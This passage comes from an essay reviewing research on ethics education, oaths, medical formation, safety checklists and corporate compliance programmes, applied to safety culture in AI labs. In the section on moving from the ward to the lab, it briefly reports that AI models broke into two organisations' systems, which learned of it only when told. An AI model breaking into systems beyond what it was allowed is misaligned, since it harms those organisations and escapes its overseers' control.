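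Appealing to people's values can be less effective. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports an experiment on 201 working scientists. Half of them spent a few minutes on a writing exercise meant to make them want to act consistently with their ethical commitments. The scientists then said how defensible they found various dubious practices and how willing they would be to use them, which puts the study on the third rung. The exercise did not make them any stricter, and there were signs that it encouraged them to rationalise. The paper also cites research in which integrity training left people overconfident about handling problems. An overconfident engineer might be less likely to ask a colleague to check a network connection.

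### The investment advisers' exam

The strongest evidence that ethics teaching can change professional conduct comes from finance. Americans who want to sell investment advice have to pass an exam, and many take the Series 66. Before 2010, about 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, and the rest covered technical material. On January 1, 2010, the split became 50–50 because the industry wanted advisers to have more technical training. The technical half covers topics such as financial ratios and types of risk, according to the *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) from NASAA, the association of state securities regulators.

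The change gave three accounting researchers a natural experiment. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, drew on records of nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded which version of the exam each adviser had passed.
2. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year, but had passed different versions. A bad branch manager or a local property crash would affect both groups.
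3. They counted misconduct in a public database of customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court cases, allowing for differences such as experience.

Advisers who had passed the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

These advisers might simply have known the rules better and so broken fewer by accident. To check, Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at theft, fraud and deceit, which anyone knows are wrong. Ethics Unwrapped puts the number of these incidents at 18,754. The difference remained, so the researchers concluded that the exam had affected what advisers saw as acceptable conduct. The change to the exam was also too abrupt and too far outside candidates' control for them to have sorted themselves neatly into honest and dishonest groups.

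The effect depended on who took the exam and where they worked. It was strongest for the least experienced advisers. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that people who had already committed misconduct responded little or not at all. MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (Walsh) reports that advisers in firms where misconduct was common were often completely unaffected. The researchers suspect that misconduct spreads between colleagues and cancels out the training.

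Advisers with more ethics training were also more likely to leave firms involved in scandals. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, the bank's advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave. Across the industry, such advisers were 6.5% more likely to leave firms that later had major scandals, Walsh writes. Their departures helped to predict the scandals, presumably because staff notice trouble before the public does. In Notre Dame's *Can ethics be taught?*, Roddel (2019) quotes Kowaleski as saying this suggests corporate culture is "self-reinforcing". The pattern is also a selection effect, since a bad firm that loses its more scrupulous staff will look worse even if it has corrupted nobody.

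The study has several weaknesses. People who passed the older exam qualified earlier, many of them around the 2008 financial crisis, and may have learned from it. The pass mark for a sister exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72% on the day the Series 66 changed, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, slightly different people may have qualified. The database also omits unreported misconduct. Finally, the reduction of a quarter is relative to a small risk, since only about one in twelve people in the industry had any misconduct on record.

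More importantly, the exam's "rules and ethics" section covered record-keeping, permitted fees and when an adviser may hold a client's money, as well as the duty to put clients first. Candidates memorised much of this to get a licence, which is very different from the slow apprenticeship that MacIntyre or Aristotle had in mind. People who favour rules could fairly cite the result as evidence for their view.

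The study fits best with the modest claim that formation helps *in addition to* rules. Advisers in the same office worked under the same laws and faced the same penalties, but those who had spent more time studying the rules and the reasons for them behaved better. The study doesn't show how either group would have behaved without the rules.

### A class about meat

Schwitzgebel had found little sign that ethicists behave better than other professors. He, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then tested whether an ordinary ethics class changes what students do. They described their study, published in 2020, as the first controlled test of how ordinary philosophy classes affect students' real moral choices, rather than their self-reports or their behavior in a laboratory.

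Researchers assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a group led by a teaching assistant. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

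Among the students who had studied meat, the share of purchases costing at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. The gap in opinions was larger, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

A second study by the same team found a similar fall in meat purchases, from 51% to 42%, but it compared students in the class with students who had not enrolled. In a trial at another Californian college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk about meat's effects on health and the climate. The students bought less meat for the next three years, which suggests that a single lesson can have a lasting effect.

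The students were buying lunch with no teacher present, which counts against the objection that they had only learned what their teachers approved of and went along with it for a while. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues said they didn't know whether it was the argument, the video or the conversation with other students that had worked. The right choice was also unusually easy, because the restaurants sold meals without meat at similar prices and the students faced the decision again almost every day.

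### Codes and oaths

A code of ethics is cheaper still than a course. The study that Mittelstadt cited on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, saw a short version of the ACM code of ethics and learned that it was central to the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in eleven situations, several of them adapted from real questions developers had posted online. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the eleven situations, for students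 or professionals.

In one situation, developers had to say whether they would write software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen did to hide its cars' emissions. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This experiment measured intentions, so it cannot show how people behave at work, and it was too small to detect a modest effect. The control group had also been told about ethical standards, which made any effect of the code harder to detect. But the result agrees with a larger study from 2018, in which many laboratories repeated a well-known experiment where people had cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. This time, the reminder did not reduce cheating.

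McNamara and colleagues found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while some of the other students said they would. This is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway. An AI lab could easily test whether stories of real disasters work better than lists of principles, using the incidents of 2026 as material.

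Oaths add a personal promise. A famous 2012 paper on such promises reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The original team failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that it contained fabricated data.

Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and many colleagues then ran a much bigger test, described in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*. The 21,506 participants, from Britain and the United States, earned money by completing online tasks and then reported their earnings for tax. Emma Young explains in an article for the British Psychological Society that the tax rate was 35% and that participants could lie without repercussions. Most participants first took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while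 a control group took none.

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best almost halved tax evasion. The rest had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which would work best, though the experts came closer. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right* reports that the oath's wording, how people took it and when they took it all made a difference, and that researchers still need to repeat the results in real settings.

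The participants had real money at stake, and no threat of punishment can explain what they did. But they faced the temptation within minutes of making the promise. An AI researcher who takes an oath on the first day of a job might face the relevant decision three years later, with a manager waiting for the answer.

The Dutch banking industry has tried oaths on a much larger scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Netherlands required senior bankers to take an oath, and in 2015 it extended the requirement to all bank staff, around 90,000 people. They swear or promise to act with integrity and care, and to put the customer's interests at the centre of their work. Under the disciplinary system that comes with the oath, staff who break the rules can be fined or banned from the industry for up to three years.

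IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions the Dutch oath as an example of a common practice but notes that studies of oaths have had mixed results. The Dutch oath's effect is hard to measure because every banker in the country must swear it, which leaves no comparison group. Even if misconduct fell, the penalties for breaking the oath and other reforms after the financial crisis could be part of the reason. Because of those penalties, the oath is partly a compliance regime, and a lab that copied only the ceremony would be trying something different.

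### Why some lessons worked

The lessons that changed conduct dealt with a particular choice that people would soon face. The plagiarism tutorial came just before students wrote their papers, and the Riverside students could buy lunch after class. Zickfeld's participants promised to be honest and then reported their income. The advisers had studied the misconduct that tempts people in their job. The ACM code, by contrast, covers all of computing in general terms, and showing it to developers had no detectable effect even on what they said they would do.

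This pattern may partly reflect what researchers can measure. They can count only specific behaviours, so they have hardly tested whether broad moral education makes people generally more careful. It might do so over many years without anyone being able to measure the effect.

Effort probably also matters. Candidates had to study for the Series 66 and could fail it, while McNamara's developers only had to look at a page. The evidence on teaching methods conflicts. Katsarov and colleagues found experiential courses the most effective, but the Riverside class used ordinary reading and discussion, and preparing for the Series 66 is mostly solitary study. The advantage of experiential teaching is clearer for what people know and say than for what they do.

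The advisers' results also suggest that teaching works best early, and that a bad workplace can undo the benefit. A lab would do better to teach new staff about safety in their first weeks than to send veterans on a course, but it might waste its money either way if their managers ignore the lesson. This supports the view that the organisation matters, but it is no reason to give up on teaching, which improved conduct in firms with less misconduct.

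Doing the right thing took little courage in any of these studies. The tax-game players gave up a little money, and the Riverside students gave up a lunch they preferred. An honest adviser may give up more, because advisers can make good money by cheating clients. But an engineer in an AI lab may have to confront a manager and delay a product, which the adviser does not have to do.

For routine checks, a lab could reasonably expect a short, specific lesson to help. The lab could tell new engineers about the open connection, have them find one in a practice environment, and use the logs to see whether they check later. But a lesson this specific comes close to teaching a rule, and it may not help in situations that nobody foresaw. A teacher's warning or a promise had already covered almost everything these studies counted. The advisers who left firms before a scandal come closest to an exception.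 Passing the exam did not require them to know when to leave an employer, so some of them may have applied what they had learned to a decision nobody had prepared them for.

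## What medicine shows about professional formation

Becoming a doctor in the United States takes four years of medical school after college and then at least three years as a resident, treating patients under supervision, compared with a few weeks of study for the Series 66, a licensing exam for investment advisers. People who favour formation cite medicine more than any other profession, and if long formation makes people act more safely in any profession, it should do so in medicine.

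### How medicine forms doctors

Medical schools choose students by grades, an entrance test and interviews, so the people they train are not a random sample. New students traditionally dissect a human body, and at most American schools they put on a white coat at a ceremony and recite an oath. Later they learn mainly on the wards, by watching and copying senior doctors. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that a student should come to "think, act, and feel like a physician", and educators still define professional identity formation in almost the same words.

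Medical schools relied on this apprenticeship long before they taught professionalism as a subject. LeBlanc (2007) noted in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records* that only a few decades earlier, most curricula had not mentioned the word "professionalism".

Surgeons also meet regularly to go over deaths and complications. Charles Bosk, a sociologist who spent eighteen months with surgeons at an American teaching hospital, described these meetings in *Forgive and Remember* (1979). He found that senior surgeons forgave a trainee's slip of technique if the trainee admitted it at once and learned from it. They were much harsher on trainees who hid a mistake or neglected a patient, because they felt such trainees could no longer be trusted. An AI lab could likewise be more forgiving of an engineer who misconfigures a network and admits it than of one who hides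 the mistake.

Doctors also work under licensing and liability, which Mittelstadt found missing from AI development. According to *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations*, American medical boards, which license doctors, took 7,942 actions in 2015, and more than 1,200 of them restricted a doctor's licence. The boards rely partly on doctors to report each other, and doctors don't always do so. The law also protects part of doctors' formation by keeping what surgeons say at error conferences out of malpractice trials in most American states. Without that protection, surgeons would probably be less candid.

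Practising doctors have both training and a licence, so researchers can rarely separate the effects of the two. Supporters of formation and supporters of rules can therefore cite the same conscientious doctor as evidence.

### Student records and later discipline

If character matters, people's behavior as students should help predict their behavior as doctors. Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues tested this in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005). They used a case-control study, which starts with people whose outcomes are known and looks back for differences between them.

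Researchers identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They matched these doctors with 469 graduates of the same schools and similar years whom no board had disciplined. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined then copied out the negative comments about professional behaviour from the doctors' student files.

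The comments described behaviour bad enough to count as unprofessional for 39.1% of the disciplined doctors and 19.2% of the others. After adjusting for test scores, failed courses and other differences, Papadakis and colleagues found that the odds of later discipline were three times as high for students with such a record as for those without one. Poor grades and low entrance-test scores also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

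Irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic or failure to follow up on a patient's care, was the best predictor of later discipline. Students whose files mentioned it at least three times had 8.5 times the odds of being disciplined. Only 20 disciplined doctors and four who were not disciplined had such files, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 40. One or two mentions made no difference after adjustment. The next best predictor was a severe inability to improve, for instance because the student argued with criticism.

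These results are hard for situationists to explain, because the disciplined doctors were 44 years old on average, and their behaviour as students still predicted trouble in a very different setting. The support for formation is less clear. Some of the comments came from admission interviews, before any training, and years of training had evidently not solved the problem for these doctors. Many other students with bad records were never disciplined. Training may have improved them, or they may have kept behaving badly without a board finding out.

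### Screening for character

A lab might conclude that it should refuse to hire people who have shown signs of irresponsibility. A worked example suggests how much this would achieve. Suppose that 10,000 students graduate and that boards eventually discipline 1% of them. If the percentages from the study hold, the numbers are:

| | Later disciplined | Never disciplined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
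| **Flagged as students** | 39 | 1,901 | 1,940 |
| **Not flagged** | 61 | 7,999 | 8,060 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 39 of the 1,940 flagged students, or 2%, would ever face discipline. A school that expelled all 1,940 would lose 1,901 doctors who would never have been disciplined, and it would still miss 61 of the 100 students who would later be disciplined.

The assumption of 1% may be too low. Boards were disciplining about 0.3% of American doctors each year, and the share who have ever been disciplined grows over a career, even if some doctors are disciplined more than once. Even if the true figure were 5%, about 90% of flagged students would never face discipline.

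A stricter flag would be more accurate but catch fewer people. If the school acted only on severe irresponsibility, about 9% of flagged students would later face discipline (again assuming 1% overall), but the school would miss more than 90 of the 100 students who would later be disciplined. Some schools do set a high bar. *Causes and characteristics of medical student referrals to a professional behaviour board* (Barnhoorn, Bolk and colleagues, 2017) reports that 93 students, or 3% of the total, were referred to the board at Leiden in the Netherlands over four and a half years.

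A frontier lab would gain fairly little from such screening, though it might not mind rejecting many good applicants, since it rejects most applicants anyway. In the example, 0.76% of those who pass the screen are disciplined, compared with 1% without screening. That reduction of about a quarter assumes that the lab knows as much about applicants as a medical school knows after teaching them for four years, and an interview would reveal much less.

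Signs of carelessness are more useful for deciding whom to supervise closely than whom to reject, because a few months of unnecessary supervision does little harm. Since 1995, the University of California, San Francisco, one of the three schools in the study, has tracked students' behaviour through all four years of medical school, according to *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (2004). A lab would also have to keep checking the work of people who passed the screen, since most of the disciplined doctors had no record of unprofessional behaviour as students.

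### What students learn from their seniors

Training can also make people worse. In 1994 the medical educators Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks argued that students learn much of their ethics from a hidden curriculum of what senior doctors joke about, whom they praise and what they tolerate.

In the same year, Chris Feudtner and colleagues published a survey of students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania who had begun working on the wards. Of the 665 who replied, 58% said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 62% thought they had lost at least some of their ethical principles. Only about a third of the students replied, and those who felt guilty about something may have been more likely to respond.

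In *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), a junior doctor in England described putting a tube into one of a patient's large veins while wearing gloves but no sterile gown, though doctors are supposed to wear both. The doctor did this because the supervising consultant did it that way and wouldn't allow any other, and trainees who resisted could expect a miserable day.

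It is hard for formal teaching to compete with what students learn by example. *Socialization to professionalism in medical schools*, a Canadian paper, cites research in which students said that lessons on professionalism made them "cringe", and calls for teachers who are exemplary role models.

Researchers disagree about whether training also makes students less empathetic. In 2009 Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues reported on 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia who answered an empathy questionnaire each year. Their scores held steady for two years and fell in the third, when they began working with patients. The following year Jerry Colliver and colleagues re-examined 11 studies and called reports of a decline "greatly exaggerated", because the changes were very small and many students had not responded. A 2011 review by Melanie Neumann and colleagues nevertheless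 concluded that empathy declines.

Students rate themselves on these questionnaires, so a lower score could mean they have become more realistic about how well they understand patients. The change may also be temporary. The sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer observed medical students in Kansas in the 1950s and found that the students became cynical while coping with medical school but grew more idealistic again as graduation approached. The missing gown is more worrying for a lab than the questionnaire results, because it concerns something a trainee did to a patient, and one senior colleague was enough to cause it.

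### Catheter infections in Michigan

Hospitals have also produced some of the best evidence on whether rules work without a culture to support them. Much of it concerns central lines, narrow tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through the tube and kill the patient. Doctors can lower the risk with five precautions: washing their hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using sterile gowns and drapes, choosing a vein under the collarbone when possible, and removing the line when the patient no longer needs it.

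Formation alone did not make doctors reliably take precautions against infection. When the intensive care specialist Peter Pronovost asked nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital to watch doctors insert central lines for a month, the nurses saw them skip at least one step with more than a third of patients. These doctors had spent years in training and presumably did not want to infect their patients.

Pronovost then helped lead a project in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days (a catheter day is one patient with a line for one day) to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after eighteen. The median fell from 2.7 to zero. The hospitals reported their own infections, and the project had no control group. But according to Dixon-Woods and Leslie's team, a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme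 improved faster than the general trend.

News stories often credited the project's success to a simple checklist of the five precautions. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) calls this a myth and argues that the project worked mainly through social pressure. Two of the project's leaders wrote the paper with three social scientists, including the Bosk who had studied surgeons.

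Forty units signed up at first, and others joined as word spread. Eventually the project covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds, and staying out would have been embarrassing. Staff joined frequent conference calls and met at workshops of up to 500 people, which they increasingly ran themselves. They came to care what their peers in other hospitals thought of them.

The organisers also had to persuade staff that infections were a problem, because many saw them as a normal part of treating very sick people. They told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that infection rates varied widely between units, which suggested that many infections were avoidable.

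The checklist gave nurses new authority over doctors, because a nurse watched each insertion and was supposed to halt it if the doctor skipped a step. Some doctors complained that this would make them look stupid, and nurses were afraid that doctors would snap at them. The organisers told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some threatened to, and the threat worked. The checklist was a rule that also formed people. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and their co-authors think repetition turned it into a kind of ritual, which staff may have followed at first for convenience and later because they could no longer imagine working any other way.

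The project had no legal authority, but it had what the paper calls "hard edges". If a unit failed to send in its data, the organisers contacted the hospital's chief executive. If the data still did not come, they asked the unit to leave the project, though none left.

This explanation is plausible, but the team developed it afterwards, and nobody had systematically observed the units during the project. The speed of the improvement also suggests that the precautions caused much of it, since cultures rarely change in three months. However, the units had started the parts of the programme meant to change their culture some months before they introduced the catheter checklist.

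### The English version

Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive care units through a government programme called Matching Michigan. The final rate was 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter days, almost the same as Michigan's. But the units joined in stages, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the programme.

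To find out why, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. The programme had transformed one of the 17, strengthened existing efforts in five and made little difference in the other 11. Many staff saw it as one more order from above. The organisers dropped the conference calls because attendance was so poor, and units had little contact with each other after the training days. Only eight of the 17 units understood that the checklist was meant to be used during an insertion, and only two always used it that way.

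In the unit that changed most, staff were shocked by how high their infection rate was. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses and persuaded colleagues to follow the new practice. Senior nurses watched the consultants as well as the trainees, so that juniors could see the same rules applied to everyone. Much the same had reportedly happened in Michigan.

The English programme is also evidence for rules, though supporters of culture often cite it as proof that a rule imposed from outside fails. The government had been pressing hospitals to control infections since the early 2000s, through inspections, official procedures for central lines and compulsory reporting of some infections. Staff found much of this harsh. Yet the first group of English units began the programme with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, less than half of Michigan's starting rate, and researchers saw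 staff widely using the recommended procedures in every unit, including the two outside the programme.

*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections fell 60% in adult units, though hospitals varied in how they detected and reported them. Since national policy applied to every unit, nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. But English hospitals reached Michigan's rate with little sign of the social movement that was supposed to explain Michigan's success. Resented rules may have caused much of the fall, perhaps because hospitals had years to absorb them.

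### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have a more famous checklist, with 19 items, from the World Health Organization. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Before cutting, for example, the team introduce themselves and confirm the patient's identity and the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals adopted the list to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

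The study had no control group, so other factors, including the effect of being watched, may have contributed. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Each hospital also had a local leader for the project and support from its managers.

A much larger test followed when Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. From mid-2010 the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

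Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website, that Ontario had told everybody to use the checklist without providing the support and training that such a change needs. The high compliance reported by Ontario's hospitals doesn't contradict this, because they were reporting on themselves. At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist. If supporters treat every success as proper use and every failure as improper use, no result could be evidence against the checklist.

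According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, one of the checklist's creators, objected that the study covered too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough, and that three months was too short. His first objection is partly right, because the results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, which would be well worth having. But they rule out anything like the halving in the original study, and they are compatible with a fall of at most about a tenth in the odds of complications. His point about complexity is stronger, because most of the Ontario patients went home the same day and few were likely to die anyway.

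In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals that gave the checklist better support. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist can evidently help, but a government that requires it should not expect the results that enthusiasts got.

### From the ward to the lab

A doctor sees the patient, but someone who develops an AI model rarely sees the people it harms. They may live in another country or not notice the harm, like the two organisations that didn't know Anthropic's models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. An engineer therefore gets little of the feedback that teaches a young doctor to be careful.

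Harm can be hard to see in hospitals too. A central-line infection usually appears days after the insertion, when several people have handled the line and nobody can tell whose lapse caused it. The Michigan organisers had to use a story and a monthly figure to make the harm visible, even to bedside staff. A lab could do something similar by inviting someone from an affected company to describe the break-in to the engineers who run the tests.

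A lab's monthly figure would have to count missed precautions, such as test runs started without anyone checking the connection, because serious incidents are too rare to track monthly. It would also need precautions that people trust. Nurses felt safe correcting doctors partly because the evidence for the five steps was strong. Cutting a test network off from the internet is about as uncontroversial as washing one's hands, but researchers still disagree about how to test a model for deception.

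The nurse's role would be the easiest part to copy. A lab could have a second person watch the set-up of each dangerous test. This observer would have the authority to stop the test and could phone a senior person if the engineer refused. The arrangement would require few resources and would not depend on the engineer's character, though it would need an observer willing to speak up.

The story of Josie King probably had such force because the people who heard it had spent years learning to think of themselves as protectors of patients. Medical and nursing schools had already formed that identity, so Michigan's organisers could appeal to it. Engineers who think of themselves mainly as builders or scientists may be sorry to hear about a break-in but not feel they have failed at their job.

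## Values programmes and compliance programmes compared in companies

Most companies hire people without the shared professional training that doctors bring to a hospital, so they have to teach or enforce any ethics they want their staff to have in common. American companies have had a legal reason to try since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines reduced penalties for companies with effective programmes for preventing and detecting crime. Most large companies then set one up. *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017) reports that many regulators came to suspect the programmes were for show. In 2004 the US Sentencing Commission added a requirement that companies promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct.

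### Paine's two strategies

Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School divided these programmes into two kinds, compliance strategies and integrity strategies, in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994). Later researchers built on the distinction and usually called her integrity strategy a "values" programme.

| | Compliance strategy | Integrity strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Prevent crimes | Help people act responsibly |
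| **Standards** | The law | The company's own values as well as the law |
| **Who leads it** | Lawyers | Managers, with help from lawyers and others |
| **Methods** | Training, less discretion for staff, audits, penalties | Training, audits and penalties, plus leadership and changes to how the company makes decisions |
| **What it assumes about staff** | They follow their material interests | They also respond to values, ideals and colleagues |

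An integrity strategy keeps the audits and penalties of a compliance programme, so studies that compare the two mostly test whether forming people helps in addition to rules, not whether it can replace them.

One of Paine's examples was the retailer Sears. In 1992, customers and officials in more than 40 states accused it of selling unnecessary car repairs. Managers had introduced sales quotas and commissions, and staff who missed their quotas risked a transfer or shorter hours. A compliance programme could have forbidden unnecessary repairs, but the quotas would still have given staff a reason to sell them.

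Some values programmes include quite specific changes. Weaver (2014), in *Encouraging ethics in organizations*, describes a company that named "respect" as one of its values and then closed its separate dining rooms for executives. He also suggests that the law tends to favour compliance programmes because a company can easily show a court its written policies and a count of the people it has disciplined, whereas it is harder to prove that staff respect each other.

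### What employees at six companies reported

The best-known comparison is *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (1999), a survey of employees at six large American companies by Treviño and colleagues. They asked staff what they thought their company's programme was for, what misconduct they had seen, whether people sought advice on ethical problems, and whether people would report a violation or bring managers bad news.

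Programmes that employees saw as based on values had the best results. Those they saw as based on compliance also helped, but less. The formal parts of a programme, such as a written code or a hotline for reporting misconduct, mattered less than whether leaders seemed committed to ethics, treated employees fairly and followed their own policies.

Treviño and colleagues report that the most harm came from a belief among staff that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, and from a culture of self-interest and unquestioning obedience. A frontier safety framework could fail in the first way if a lab's engineers came to think of it as something written for regulators and journalists.

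Two of the same researchers found a similar pattern within a single large financial company (Weaver and Treviño, 1999, *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*). Seeing the company's ethics programme as oriented towards values was associated with better results on seven outcomes, while seeing it as oriented towards compliance was associated with better results on only four. Weaver thinks the two can reinforce each other, since staff are more likely to accept monitoring and discipline from a company that seems to mean what it says about values. A company that never dismisses anyone for serious violations will also struggle to persuade people that its values are real.

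### Fear of getting caught and belief in the rules

People may follow a rule at work because they are afraid of getting caught breaking it, or because they think the company is entitled to make it. The psychologist Tom Tyler and the management researcher Steven Blader compared these motives in two studies published in 2005, which they describe in an article for NYU Stern.

Tyler and Blader measured fear by asking employees how closely supervisors checked that they followed rules, and how much it would hurt to be caught breaking one. They measured belief by asking whether employees shared the company's values and saw its authority as legitimate. Employees then said how often they followed rules, how often they broke them, and how often they followed them when nobody would know. This last behaviour, which Tyler and Blader call *deference*, is the closest of the three to safety culture.

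In the first study, of 540 employees at a multinational bank, belief predicted all three behaviours better than fear did. The second study, of 4,430 employees in many American industries, had more mixed results. Belief was again the better predictor of deference and of not breaking rules, but monitoring and penalties mattered more for ordinary rule-following. Employees who expected to be caught also behaved better on all three measures.

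That is roughly what one would expect if monitoring mainly affects behaviour that managers can see. A lab could get engineers to fill in checklists by auditing the checklists, but it would depend more on the engineers' beliefs for anything the audits did not cover.

The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, a summary for managers, goes much further and advises companies to reduce or eliminate monitoring, since external pressure may undermine people's own motives. The second study doesn't support this, because the employees who expected to be caught breaking rules followed them more. Tyler is more careful in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005). He accepts that monitoring can work if a company spends enough on it, but estimates that incentives explain only about a tenth of the variation in employees' behaviour. He thinks staff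 come to see rules as legitimate mainly when the company makes its decisions through fair procedures.

Tyler and Blader's measure of legitimacy makes their results hard to apply to safety. It included the statement "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified." Employees who agree with this will naturally report that they follow rules, but they may also be the least likely to refuse when a supervisor tells them to skip a check. Treviño and colleagues had found that unquestioning obedience was among the most damaging features of a company's culture, so a lab should want this kind of legitimacy only if its employees are also willing to argue.

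Later research supports both sides. In *Armed and dangerous*, Tyler and two colleagues studied soldiers and police officers and again found that belief in an organisation's legitimacy encouraged people to follow its rules. Borry and colleagues (2018), in *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following*, used surveys and experiments to show that people follow rules more when an organisation writes them down and applies them consistently. Consistent enforcement may also help make rules seem fair, which would strengthen belief in the organisation's legitimacy as well as fear of punishment.

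### Why the surveys may mislead

In most of these studies, the same people described both the programme and its results. Employees who like their company will tend to say that its programme is about values, that its leaders are fair and that their colleagues behave well. These answers would correlate even if the programme had done nothing. Tyler and Blader tried to avoid this problem by asking 831 supervisors to rate their employees, but a supervisor can hardly know what an employee does when nobody is looking.

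Counts of observed misconduct are also hard to interpret. A good programme teaches people to recognise misconduct, so they may report seeing more of it in the first year even if less is happening.

Companies also choose their own programmes. One with honest managers may choose a values programme, while one that has just paid a large fine may hire lawyers and tighten its controls. Compliance programmes would then look less effective than they are, because troubled companies use them more. The study of a single financial company avoids this problem, since everybody there had the same programme. But staff there may have seen the programme differently because they had different bosses.

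Some of the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. ECI, a membership body for people who run ethics programmes, reports in *State of Ethics in Large Companies* that companies that invest in ethics "reap an enormous return". Its evidence is again a survey of employees. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* notes that academic studies of failed programmes are rare.

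Better surveys would help a little. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi warn that senior managers almost certainly have a rosier view of their company than junior staff do, and that people will answer less candidly if regulators can see their responses. They recommend that an independent body run the same survey across an industry. But only an experiment could show that a programme had caused the difference.

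### When a fine becomes a price

The experiment usually cited against penalties took place in day-care centres in Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded lateness at ten centres for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and dropped it twelve weeks later.

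Gneezy and Rustichini report that lateness rose to nearly twice its earlier level after the centres introduced the fine, and did not fall again when the centres removed it. Economists call this *motivational crowding out*, in which an outside incentive weakens a motive people already had. On this account, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once they could pay for the extra time, they thought of it as a service, and they still did after it became free.

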